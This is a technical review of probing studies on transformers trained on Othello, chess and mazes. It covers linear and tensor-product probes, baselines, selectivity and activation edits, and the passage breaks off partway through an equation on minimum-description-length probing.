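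When a first-layer attention head attends to an earlier move such as A4, it multiplies the vector for that token by two of its weight matrices and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Nanda and colleagues computed this result from the weights for each of the 60 squares and measured its cosine similarity with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was −0.862, whereas two random directions in 512 dimensions rarely have a cosine further from zero than 0.1. The "empty" direction is therefore close to the opposite of the vector that a head adds when somebody has played on the square.

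The timing also fits, because the probe's accuracy at telling empty from filled squares rose from 76.8% before the first attention step to 98.9% immediately after it, before the first MLP. Nanda and colleagues also compared 4,569 partial games containing the move A4 with legal variants in which another move replaced it. They measured how much each head's output changed the probe's estimate that A4 was empty. Different heads were responsible depending on which player had made the move, as expected if each head follows only one player's moves.

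Flips make it harder to work out who owns a disc than whether a square is empty, but linear probes can read the flips too. Nanda and colleagues trained probes to identify the discs that the latest move flipped. The F1 score rose from 74.8 in the first column of their results to a peak of 97.1.

These probes find the discs that the last move flipped, and a complete description of the current board leaves that information out. Suppose that White has just placed a disc and the next three squares in a line all hold white discs. The move may have flipped one or two of those discs, and the board looks the same either way. Because the point of view changes after every move, a disc that keeps its colour switches its owner label between "mine" and "yours" each turn, while a disc that flips keeps its label. In the game C5, C6, the disc on D5 is black after the first move, with White to play, and white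 after the second, with Black to play, so it is "yours" both times.

A transformer cannot use the flips to update the board after every move, as a programmer naturally would, because each update would need the result of the one before. A 60-move game would take about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has 8. Nanda and colleagues describe the flipped directions as unexpected and as a hint about how the model computes the board. They also found that editing the activations along these directions changes the predicted moves, so the model probably uses this information.

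### Whether "linear" describes the model or the labels

Li and colleagues correctly found that linear probes can't recover disc colours from Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues later showed that linear probes can recover disc owners, meaning whether each disc belongs to the player to move or the opponent, and they state that this doesn't contradict the earlier result. It is less clear whether they discovered that the model represents the board linearly or made the representation linear by relabelling the board.

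Nanda and colleagues discuss this with an example from Wattenberg, in which a network has a perfect model of the physical world and one neuron's activation equals the squared distance between two objects. Newton's law of gravity depends on this squared distance. We could say that the network represents distance nonlinearly, because recovering it requires a square root. We could also say that the network represents squared distance linearly, and that squared distance is the more natural quantity for computing gravity. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

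The wrong label does much better in this example than in Othello. If distances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a linear probe for plain distance would explain about 94% of the variance from the squared-distance neuron. Many researchers would call that a linear representation of distance and not look for a better description. In Othello, the relationship between colour and owner reverses every turn, so a linear probe for the wrong label recovers almost nothing. How wrong a label is therefore doesn't reliably predict how low the probe will score.

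If we could relabel without limits, we could pick any direction in the activations, define a property as whatever varies along it, and make the empty claim that the network represents that property linearly. The claim about owners has content because a program can compute the owner labels from the moves without access to the network, and the same simple definition covers every square in every game. The idea for these labels also came from the behaviour of a neuron, not from trying hundreds of labellings until one worked.

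I think "linear" best describes a relation between the activations and a set of labels. Once the labels are fixed, whether a weighted sum of the activations can recover them is a fact about the model. In Othello-GPT, owners are linearly decodable but colours are not. The phrase "the board is linear" leaves out which labels it refers to, and this is where the two papers seem to disagree.

Two findings that don't depend on what humans find natural also suggest that owner labels suit the model's computations better than colour labels. The layer 5 neuron is simple to describe in terms of owners but awkward to describe in terms of colours. Nanda and colleagues also changed the predicted moves by adding an owner direction to the activations, which worked about as well as Li's more complicated edits with nonlinear probes.

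A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a representation is nonlinear. The researchers may have chosen labels that seem natural to people, while the network linearly represents the board in other terms. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

### Squares and owners as separate factors

Even with the right labels, an ordinary linear probe makes 192 unrelated yes-or-no predictions, one for each combination of 64 squares and 3 labels. It doesn't encode that D4 is next to D5 or that "mine" means the same on both. Li and colleagues had already noticed signs of more structure. When they plotted the probe weights as points and joined the points of neighbouring squares, the result looked somewhat like the board's grid, and more clearly so than for a network with random weights.

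Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that looks for this structure directly. It relies on an idea that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in a neural network. Each position in the structure, called a role, has a vector, and so does each thing that can occupy a position, called a filler. In Othello the roles are squares and the fillers are mine, yours and empty. If $r_s$ is the vector for square $s$ and $f_{y(s)}$ is the vector for its contents, the whole board is the matrix

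$$B = \sum_{s} r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top}.$$

To find out what is on D5, we multiply $B$ by the square vector for D5. If the square vectors all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the other squares contribute zero and the product is the filler vector for D5. We then check which of the three filler vectors it matches.

The tensor product probe applies this to an activation $h$. It learns a linear map $M$ that turns the 512 numbers of $h$ into a matrix $B$, a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each label. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

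$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c, \qquad B = M(h).$$

After training, this score is still a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, so the probe also has 192 directions. They are all computed from the same 64 square vectors, 3 label vectors and map, whereas an ordinary probe learns each direction independently.

Lee and colleagues report 99% accuracy for both kinds of probe at layer 7. Their main tensor product probe uses 52 numbers for each square vector and 2 for each label vector. It does worse with one number per label, and two are enough because softmax depends only on the differences between the three label scores. In the learned label vectors, one axis separates empty from filled squares and the other separates the two players' discs.

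With 64 numbers per square vector, this success would prove nothing about shared structure, because each square could have its own coordinate. The map could then give each square any pair of directions, and the probe would be an ordinary linear probe written in a different form. Lee and colleagues confirm this by showing that the directions they derive from the full-sized probe match those of separately trained linear probes almost perfectly. The smaller probe is informative because its squares must share coordinates. With 56 numbers per square, the derived directions still closely resemble the ordinary ones.

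The compression is fairly modest, though. Lee and colleagues compare the 52-number probe's 56,582 parameters with the 98,304 of an ordinary linear probe, but a third of the ordinary probe's parameters encode a redundant direction for each square. Two directions for each of 64 squares need only $128 \times 512 = 65{,}536$ parameters, and the 52-number probe has about 14% fewer than that. A second version of their probe splits each square into a row and a column, with 8 numbers for each. It has 65,670 parameters and can again give every square its own pair of directions, so its high accuracy isn't evidence that the model separates rows from columns.

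Lee and colleagues also checked whether the ordinary probe's weights can be compressed. They used a truncated singular value decomposition, which approximates the 192 directions as mixtures of the $k$ most important ones. With $k = 80$, the truncated probe has about as many parameters as their 52-number probe but only 85% accuracy, and it reaches 99% only at $k = 120$. They infer that their probe captures more than a low-rank approximation. I find this comparison less convincing than it looks because the truncation compresses a finished probe without further training, while the tensor product probe was trained to predict the board under its constraint from the start. A fairer comparison would use a linear probe trained with a limit on its rank. The 52-number probe can also use up to $52 \times 2 = 104$ directions of the activation space, compared with 80 for the truncated one.

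The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. For each square with $k$ neighbours on the board, Lee and colleagues found the $k$ vectors nearest to that square's vector. About 60% of these belonged to the square's neighbours, and most of the rest belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal. The row and column distance between two squares also predicted the similarity of their vectors, with an $R^2$ of 0.54.

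Some of this could come from the probe's design or from the boards themselves, since neighbouring squares tend to have related contents. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained two more probes, both of which reached 99% accuracy on their own data. The first used boards with a random label on each square, and its $R^2$ was 0.03. The second used real Othello boards but replaced the model's activations with artificial ones. Lee and colleagues assigned a random vector to each combination of square and label, then added up the 64 vectors that matched each board. This probe's $R^2$ was 0.24. Regularities in Othello positions therefore produce a fair amount of board-like geometry by themselves, and Othello-GPT's activations add a good deal more.

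The square vectors are not unique. We can stretch or skew all of them together and adjust the map $M$ to compensate, which leaves every score unchanged but alters the similarities between the vectors. Their exact geometry therefore depends partly on where training happened to converge. The comparison with the other two probes still has some value, because it shows that the same kind of probe does not produce this geometry by default.

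Lee and colleagues then edited the board through the factored form. To change the contents of D5, they replaced the product of the D5 vector and the old label's vector with the product of the D5 vector and the new label's vector, converted the difference back into a change in the activation, and applied that change at every layer. Over 1,000 test cases, the model's predicted moves matched the edited board with almost no errors, even when they edited several squares at once. The test was somewhat lenient, because they tried a range of edit strengths for each case. The edits confirm that the probe's directions affect the model's predictions. But edits with ordinary linear directions did about as well, so the results give no reason to prefer the factored description to the 192 separate directions.

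Unlike the earlier results, the tensor product probes are evidence that the 192 directions are related to each other, and that part of this relationship follows the layout of the board. Separate probes could be accurate without any such pattern. Lee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and owners. Showing that would require evidence about how the later layers use the board state, such as an attention head or neuron that uses a square's position independently of its contents. They also acknowledge that their probe can only find a structure that researchers have specified in advance, so it depends on a good guess about the right description, as did the choice between colours and owners.

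## Probing for pieces in chess and for walls in mazes

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) tested whether linear probes can also recover the board from a model trained on human chess games. Chess has twelve kinds of piece and every move empties at least one square, whereas an Othello square has only three possible labels and never empties once filled. Earlier probes had done much worse on the Othello model trained on human games than on the one trained on synthetic games of random moves. Karvonen suspected that the 132,921 human Othello games were too few, and trained the chess model on 16 million games from the chess website Lichess.

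### A chess game read one character at a time

Karvonen trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer transformer, both with the same width as Othello-GPT. The input is ordinary game notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and each of its 32 possible characters is a token. "Nf3" means a knight moves to f3, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, each had diverged from every training game by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't replaying memorised games.

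This notation contains part of the board state. "Nf3" is more or less the label "knight on f3", but nothing in the text indicates that g1 is now empty. Castling, written O-O, moves a king and a rook without naming any square. The notation that Toshniwal and colleagues used names both squares, as in "g1f3", but not the piece. How much a model has to compute before a probe can read a given label therefore depends on the notation as well as the rules.

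For each square, Karvonen trained a linear probe with 13 classes: empty, plus six types of piece for each player. The 64 probes have 425,984 weights in total. On White's turns, the probes read the model's activations at the full stop after the move number, as in "1.e4 e5 2.", and on Black's turns, at the space after White's move. At both points the last move is complete and the next has not begun, whereas halfway through a move such as "Nf3" it would be unclear which board the label should describe.

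Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the 16-layer model and 99.1% for the 8-layer model. On untrained networks, the figures were 74.7% and 75.0% respectively. Probes recovered the board accurately by layer 6 of the 8-layer model, but took until layer 12 of the 16-layer model to reach similar accuracy. A deeper model apparently doesn't compute the board as early as it can.

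### Colour or player to move

Karvonen trained one set of probes on White's turns and another on Black's, with pieces labelled "mine" and "yours". Within each set, these labels are equivalent to white and black, as they were for the separate odd-move and even-move probes in Othello. In an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen also tried a single probe for white and black pieces across all turns, which reached only 86%.

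That result looks like the failure of colour probes in Othello. With 24 pieces left, a probe that recognised every type of piece but guessed its colour would misclassify 12 of the 64 squares and score 81%. A chess probe can do better than guessing because most pieces near White's edge of the board are white, so 86% is about what we would expect if the model stores each piece's owner but not its colour.

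Other chess models don't fit this pattern. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) used white and black labels on all turns and still got 97.0% from a 12-layer transformer trained on 16 million Lichess games. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) also used fixed colours. It found that the weights of a probe for piece type and colour together are roughly the sum of the weights of separate probes for type and colour, which suggests that colour has its own direction in that model.

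The rules of chess, unlike those of Othello, make colour useful for a model to store. A white pawn on e4 advances to e5 and a black one to e3, so colour matters apart from whose turn it is. This doesn't explain why Karvonen's colour probe did worse. The three studies differ in notation, model size and where the probe reads, and any of these differences could be responsible. Balogh and Jelasity read at the last token of each move, and Davis and colleagues at the last five tokens of each game.

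(Balogh and Jelasity call their accuracies comparable to Karvonen's. That holds for the probes they trained together with the model, which scored 98% to 100%. But joint training rewards the model for making the board readable, so those scores aren't evidence that next-move prediction alone produces a board. The probes they trained afterwards scored 82% to 97%.)

### Empty squares, rooks at home and repeated openings

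At least half of a chessboard is always empty, and each capture empties it further. A probe that recognises empty squares and little else can therefore have respectable accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity also report "piece accuracy", which counts only the squares that hold a piece or on which the probe predicts one. By this measure, accuracy falls from 97.0% to 91.8% on Lichess games, and from 84.2% to 60.1% for a model trained on 500,000 random games. Their probes get worse at finding pieces as a game goes on, while overall accuracy stays high because the board is emptying. Giving squares with pieces 2 to 20 times as much weight in training helped only slightly.

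Pieces that stay on their starting squares cause a different problem. White's queenside rook starts on a1. It can't move on White's first turn, because a pawn and a knight block it, and Black needs at least three moves to capture it. Suppose we read the board before each of White's first ten moves in 100 games, which gives 1,000 positions. In 10 of the games, White castles queenside on move 8, which takes the rook from a1 to d1. In the other 90, the rook stays on a1. The square is then empty in only 20 positions, those before moves 9 and 10 in the 10 games with castling. A "probe" that ignores the activations and always outputs "my rook" is right in the other 980, an accuracy of 98%.

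This guess still gets a high F1, because the label here is common rather than rare. For "my rook on a1", precision is 0.98, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.99. The guess fails only on the label "a1 is empty", where its recall is zero. The 20 positions without the rook are needed to tell whether a probe is reading anything or just making the same guess.

Karvonen's F1 scores for untrained networks fit this account. Kings score 0.64 to 0.68 and rooks about 0.64, whereas knights and bishops, which usually leave their starting squares early, score 0.47 to 0.52. For the trained models, every piece type scores between 0.97 and 1.00. A probe could not score that high by guessing the starting position, but because the scores are pooled over all squares, it could still do badly on a few of them.

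People also repeat openings, so even a test game that is not in the training data may share its first ten positions with thousands of training games. Davis and colleagues removed duplicate games from their data, but not shared openings. Karvonen's post reports that excluding the first five moves from the training data did not change the probes' accuracy, which suggests that openings contributed little to it.

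A harder test is to begin each game with random moves. Balogh and Jelasity did this with their models, though not specifically with their probes. An opponent that chose its moves to provoke an invalid prediction succeeded against the Lichess model in just under 40% of games that began with moves from the training data, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. The model evidently follows the rules less reliably in unfamiliar positions, and testing a probe only on human games would not show whether the decoded board also gets worse there.

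*Playing Dumb* (2026) probes Maia-2, a chess model that predicts human moves at a chosen skill level, for 172 properties such as king safety and control of particular squares. It balances uneven labels by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples for each property, so guessing scores 50%. However, balanced scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary positions. If a property holds in 1% of positions and a detector is right 95% of the time on both classes, about 84% of the positions it flags in ordinary play will be false positives.

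### A probe for player skill

Lichess games come with the players' Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from past results. The moves determine the board state but not a player's rating. A strong player and a weak one can play the same thirty moves, so no probe could predict ratings correctly every time.

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, against 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The gap was small partly because most of the players had similar ratings. A second probe, which only classified players as below 1550 or above 2050, was right 90.5% of the time, against 69.3% on the untrained network.

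Linear probes decoded player skill best at the last layer, after the layer where board probes peaked. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model computes the board state and some candidate moves alongside its estimate of skill, then uses that estimate to choose among the moves. Consistent with this, *Playing Dumb* found that probe accuracy in Maia-2 stayed largely flat from the lowest skill setting to the highest, so simulating a weaker player apparently doesn't require a poorer encoding of the position.

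Karvonen also changed how well the model played by editing its activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, the 16-layer model scored 16.7% against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Adding the difference between the average activations in strong and weak players' games raised the score to 43.2%. Before this edit, the model had probably been predicting the poor moves that usually follow other poor ones.

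### Removing a piece from the encoded board

Karvonen tested whether the model uses its encoded board in 5,000 positions. In each position, he found a piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2. He subtracted the probe's direction for that piece ("my pawn on c2") from the residual stream at several layers, without changing the text of the game. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece.

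| 16-layer model | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

An edit that merely stopped the model from moving the pawn would produce much of the rise from 40.5% to 92.0%, because most moves by other pieces stay legal when a pawn disappears. The first column is more informative. Since 92.0% of the edited model's moves were legal without the piece and only 85.4% were legal with it, at least 6.6% were legal only because the piece was gone. Moving the queen onto the vacated c2 would be an example. For the unedited model, that share is at most 0.1%. The edited model therefore sometimes treated the square as empty, as the board account predicts.

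The edit also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength in each case, the success rate rose to about 98%. This is an upper bound, because he chose each strength by its outcome.

Balogh and Jelasity found only a weak causal link between decoded boards and predicted moves. But their probes read the last layer, where a model has little computation left to use the board. Karvonen edited one layer at a time, and the results fit this explanation. In the 8-layer model, editing the best layer gave 85.5% legal moves, but editing the last gave 42.5%, barely more than the 41.0% without any edit.

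### Walls and connections in mazes

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) probes for walls in a maze instead of pieces on a board. The input describes the maze as a list of open connections between neighbouring cells, in random order, followed by a start cell and a target cell. The model has to output the shortest path between them. Because the maze doesn't change, the model only has to pair up the coordinates in each connection and keep the result, without updating a state.

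They trained a linear probe for each combination of layer, cell and direction (four per cell) to predict whether there is a wall. All the probes read the model's activations at the marker that opens the path, after the model has received the whole maze. Accuracy peaked at layer 2 in their best model, which has about 9.6 million parameters. Probe accuracy was above 90% for the successful models from which the maze could be decoded, but never exceeded 80% for models that solved mazes poorly.

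Of the 144 labels for a 6×6 maze, 24 are trivial because they describe outer walls, which are always there. The other 120 describe 60 possible inner walls, each counted twice, once from each side. If a probe gets every outer wall right, an average accuracy of 90% means 88% on the inner walls. The inner-wall labels are much better balanced than the labels for chess squares. A maze that connects all 36 cells without loops has 35 openings and 25 inner walls, so always answering "open" would be right only 58% of the time.

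Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not edit the encoded maze. They found that the probes and the model's solutions improved most during the same stretches of training, which they call suggestive but incomplete evidence that the model uses the encoded maze. Their best model reached the target in 99.2% of one set of 6×6 mazes but took a valid path in only 84.0%, so it sometimes went through walls. Some of their models solved mazes well even though linear probes could not read the maze from them.

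In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) looked for connections instead of walls. They also used a different token, the semicolon that follows each connection in the maze description. Some attention heads in the first layer attend from the semicolon to the connection's two coordinates and combine them there. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after this layer, then used decision trees to find which features indicated a given connection. One model had a single feature for each connection. A second model, which encodes token positions differently, also had a generic feature shared by all connections.

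Switching features on or off changed the paths, and adding a connection worked better than removing one. In the second model, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases. Removing one always failed, because the test mazes had more connections than the model could handle even before the intervention.

Whether probes and autoencoders find the same directions in mazes is unsettled. Spies and colleagues compared their autoencoder features with the vectors that the attention heads write, but not with probe directions. In the second model, the features and vectors matched closely once they accounted for the generic feature. They argue that earlier edits with probes failed because a single probe direction mixes the specific feature with the generic one. This is plausible for the second model, but a direct test would involve training a probe and an autoencoder on the same token of the same model.

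Davis and colleagues compared linear probes with autoencoders within one chess model. Edits built from linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, against 41% for edits built from autoencoder features. This counts against the claim by Spies and colleagues that autoencoders are generally better at isolating world models. But the results don't strictly conflict, because Davis and colleagues built their edits from combinations of features, whereas Spies and colleagues switched individual ones.

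### What carries over from one game to another

"My disc is on D5", "there is a knight on f3" and "there is a wall north of this cell" are the same kind of label. Each gives a location and what is there, and a program can compute it from the input without access to the model. Each is also unambiguous as long as the probe is applied when no move is half finished. It is therefore reasonable to ask the same question in all three settings.

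The scores are harder to compare. The best linear probes reached 99.6% in both Othello and chess, but the chess probe had 13 classes and a board that is mostly empty, while the Othello probe had three classes and a board that is about half full. The models also had to infer different amounts from their input. Othello discs can flip many times after a player has placed them, chess notation gives some piece locations directly, and the maze description lists every opening.

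Accuracy per square also doesn't determine how many boards are entirely right. A chess probe with 99.6% accuracy per square makes about one error in every four boards, so at least 74% of its boards must be entirely right. At lower accuracies, the share depends more on how the errors cluster. In *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking chess games, the smallest transformer got 95.61% of labels right, but it got all 75 labels for a position right only 26.02% of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have gotten all 75 right about 3% of the time.

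Presence labels are also pointless when the model receives the board as input. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies such a chess model, so it probes instead for pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king. It compares the probe with one trained on the raw board, since decoding pins is only interesting if the model has computed something that a weighted sum of the piece locations cannot.

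## How accurate a probe must be, and against what baseline

Calling a board decodable means that a particular kind of probe, applied to a particular layer, recovers the contents of some share of squares in games outside the probe's training data. That share is hard to interpret without also knowing how many whole boards the probe gets right and what a far simpler method would score on the same positions.

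### From squares to whole boards

An Othello board has 64 squares, so a probe with a small error rate per square can still get many boards wrong. If the probe is right on each square with probability $a$ and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right with probability $a^{64}$.

| Probe | Accuracy per square | Wrong squares per board | Perfect boards if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
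| Linear, owner, after layer 1 (Hazineh and colleagues) | 90.8% | 5.9 | 0.2% |
| Nonlinear, colour, best layer (Li and colleagues) | 98.3% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Linear, owner, best layer (Nanda and colleagues) | 99.6% | 0.26 | 77% |

Errors on different squares are unlikely to be independent. A move that flips three discs in a line can leave a probe wrong about all three, and a difficult position probably produces several errors at once. Clustering puts the same number of errors on fewer boards, so the true share of perfect boards is probably higher than the table suggests. At 99.6% accuracy, at least 74% of boards must be perfect, as for the chess probe, which leaves limited room for this effect. At 98.3%, the errors could affect every board or only 1.7% of them. Finding the actual share requires counting the perfect boards directly.

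The count matters because whether a move is legal can depend on a single disc. After C5 and C6, a probe that misreads only D5 is right on 63 of 64 squares, or 98.4%. On the board it reports, the legal move D6 is illegal and the illegal moves B7 and F3 are legal. In some other positions, a wrong disc doesn't change which moves are legal.

### How accuracy changes during a game

Nanda and colleagues applied their linear probes at every layer and looked for the earliest layer at which the probes classified all 64 squares correctly. As games went on, the share of positions in which no layer gave a perfect board grew, and accuracy per square also fell in the end game. From about move 30, the model's top-ranked moves were correct at an earlier layer than the board in some positions. This pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the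 legal moves playable.

Two explanations remain possible for lower probe accuracy late in the game. Every empty square is more likely to be a legal move by then, so the model may predict moves by simpler rules and never finish computing the board. Or the model may have difficulty computing late boards and have learned the simpler rules for that reason.

Some of the decline could also come from how the probe is scored. Empty squares are easy to classify, and after $t$ moves the board holds $t + 4$ discs. Suppose a probe never misreads an empty square and always misreads 0.8% of discs. Its error per square rises from 0.18% after move 10 to 0.68% after move 50, even though it reads each disc equally well. If errors are independent, the share of boards it reads perfectly falls from 89% to 65%. Researchers could remove this effect by reporting accuracy on discs alone for each move number.

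Lost turns are another possible cause. They should be more common when few empty squares remain, and after one, the owner labels that Nanda and colleagues use are reversed. If the model follows the real player, the probe will then count as wrong on nearly every disc, even though the model has tracked the board correctly. Comparing games with and without lost turns would show how much this contributes.

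Li and colleagues sorted squares by how long they had held their current contents. For nonlinear probes of moderate size, accuracy was highest on squares that had last changed neither very recently nor very long ago. They interpreted the drop on long-unchanged squares as forgetting. But a square can go 40 moves without changing only if the game has lasted at least 40 moves, so the drop could instead reflect the general decline in accuracy late in the game.

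### What simpler methods score

The simplest baseline is to answer "empty" for every square, which is wrong about 53% of the time. Averaged over the 59 positions from the first move to the second-last, the board holds 34 discs, which cover 53.1% of the squares, or slightly fewer if some games end early. Li and colleagues give a figure of 52.95% in the text, where they are discussing error rates, but give an error rate of 47% in a footnote. The 47% seems to be the baseline's accuracy, mislabeled as an error rate.

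The correction raises the baseline error for their linear colour probes. A probe that recognises empty squares and guesses the colour of each disc at random should have an error of about 26.5%, rather than the 23.5% that follows from the footnote. Their best linear probe had an error of 20.4%. To match that, a probe that never misread an empty square would have to name the colour of about 61% of discs correctly.

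Nanda and colleagues used a better baseline, which guesses the most likely contents of each square at each move number, based on 60,000 training games. This accounts for how the board fills up but ignores the moves of the game in question, and it is right 61.8% of the time. Their linear colour probe scored almost the same, 62.2%, on activations from before the first attention layer, which contain only the latest move and its place in the sequence.

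A tougher baseline uses all the moves but ignores flips. *How High Is 0.6?* finds that knowing where players have placed discs is enough to score about 80% on owner labels and 76% on colours. A linear colour probe on Othello-GPT scores 74.5%, so it gives no evidence that the model has computed anything beyond placement. The owner probe scores 98.6%.

*How High Is 0.6?* also proposes a way to put scores on a common scale. If $A$ is the probe's score, $F$ the baseline (the "floor") and $C$ the best score possible from the full input (the "ceiling"), the share of the available improvement that the probe recovers is

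$$U = \frac{A - F}{C - F}.$$

In Othello $C$ is 100%, because the moves determine the board.

| Baseline | Its accuracy | $U$ for a 90.8% probe | $U$ for a 99.6% probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "empty" | 47% | 83% | 99% |
| Most likely contents for the square and move number | 61.8% | 76% | 99% |
| Placed discs without flips (owner labels) | 80% | 54% | 98% |

The choice of baseline barely affects how the best probe is judged, but it changes whether a mediocre one counts as accurate. The test positions matter too. Answering "empty" for every square is right on 59 of 64 squares (92%) after one move, but on only 5 (8%) after 55 moves. A test set with many early positions would therefore make any probe look better than it is, unless the researchers computed the baseline on the same positions.

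### What an untrained network scores

A probe can recover part of the board even from a network with random weights, because the network's activations still depend on the moves. Linear colour probes on such a network had errors of 26.7% to 28.9% across the layers, compared with 20.4% to 23.1% on the model trained on synthetic games. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, and the standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. But the gap is small, so they concluded that linear probes had found little.

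The probe on Nanda and colleagues' untrained network scored far lower, at 34% to 37% accuracy. Different labels cannot explain this, because the same squares are empty under both labellings. Always answering "empty" would score about 47% either way, and a properly fitted probe should do at least that well. The figures are close to the 33% expected from choosing among three labels at random. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also reports a score near 33% for a probe retrained after the removal of its original directions. The probe may have failed to train, or the scoring may have differed. Until somebody repeats the test, these numbers are a poor baseline, and using them exaggerates how much the trained model adds.

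A better baseline would be the accuracy of a fully trained linear probe that reads owners, rather than colours, from a random network. Attention in such a network still brings in earlier moves, so the probe's accuracy might approach the 80% available from disc placement. The 99.6% result would still be impressive against that baseline, but scores around 90% would be much less so.

### Whether the probe computes the board itself

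Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a strong probe may compute the board itself or memorise the answers. Reporting a higher accuracy doesn't help, because a probe that computed the board itself would also be very accurate.

Probing an untrained network partly tests whether the probe computes the board itself. Replacing the linear probe with a nonlinear one lowered the error only from about 27% to about 26% on the untrained network, whereas the error fell to 1.7% at the best layer of the trained one. So probes of that size, trained on that much data, could not reconstruct the board from the untrained network's scrambled encoding of the moves. But the trained network might encode the moves in a way that makes the board easier for a probe to compute, or it might do most of the computation and leave the last step to the probe. The latter seems to have happened with colours, since the probe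 only had to combine a disc's owner with whose turn it was.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers who study language models have a test for memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. The real task was to name each word's part of speech, from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define

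$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. Its success on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, generally did not improve selectivity.

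It isn't obvious how to carry this over to Othello. The closest equivalent of a word is a move token, and there are only 60 of them. If we gave each token a random board as its label, a linear probe could learn all 60 boards wherever the latest move is linearly readable, so selectivity would be very low even for a probe that read the real board accurately. If we instead gave every sequence of moves its own random board, no probe could predict the labels of unseen games, so any probe that read the real board would look highly selective.

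*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a more useful control. Its probes predict whether patching a given hidden state into a language model will succeed. Success depends partly on how early in the chain of reasoning the state comes from, so one control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. In Othello, we could swap the boards of different games at the same move number. The labels would still reflect each square's usual contents at that stage, but not the particular game. A probe could then score at most about 62% on new games, the same as guessing each square's most likely contents, so the selectivity of the 99.6% probe would be about 38 points.

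Another problem with control tasks, in language and games alike, is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. If a representation makes word identity easy to read, random tags are easy to learn from it. Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can supply the answers to a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this after its own probing method scored 74.48% on random tags. That method had the lowest selectivity in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

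For Othello, high selectivity is not reliable evidence that a representation encodes the board state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as a sign of encoding, but random labels test only whether a probe can memorise. The main worry with Othello is that the probe might learn the rule for flipping discs. If the activations held only a copy of the move list, a large probe that learned this rule would do well on real boards and badly on random labels, so it would be highly selective.

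To control for this, researchers could label the same move sequences with the boards that a different flipping rule would produce, using the general definition of a game from Chawla and colleagues. A probe that works out boards from moves should be able to learn either rule, while one that reads a board already computed by the model should do much better on the true rule. The two rules would agree on every empty square and many discs, so the comparison should count only the squares where they differ.

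### How much effort the probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure accuracy and effort together instead of choosing a probe size and then checking its selectivity. They imagine that Alice has both the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe lets her send the labels in fewer bits, but the total also includes the bits needed to describe the probe.

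One version, the online code, charges for the probe indirectly. Alice sends a first block of $n_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both of them train a probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)},$$

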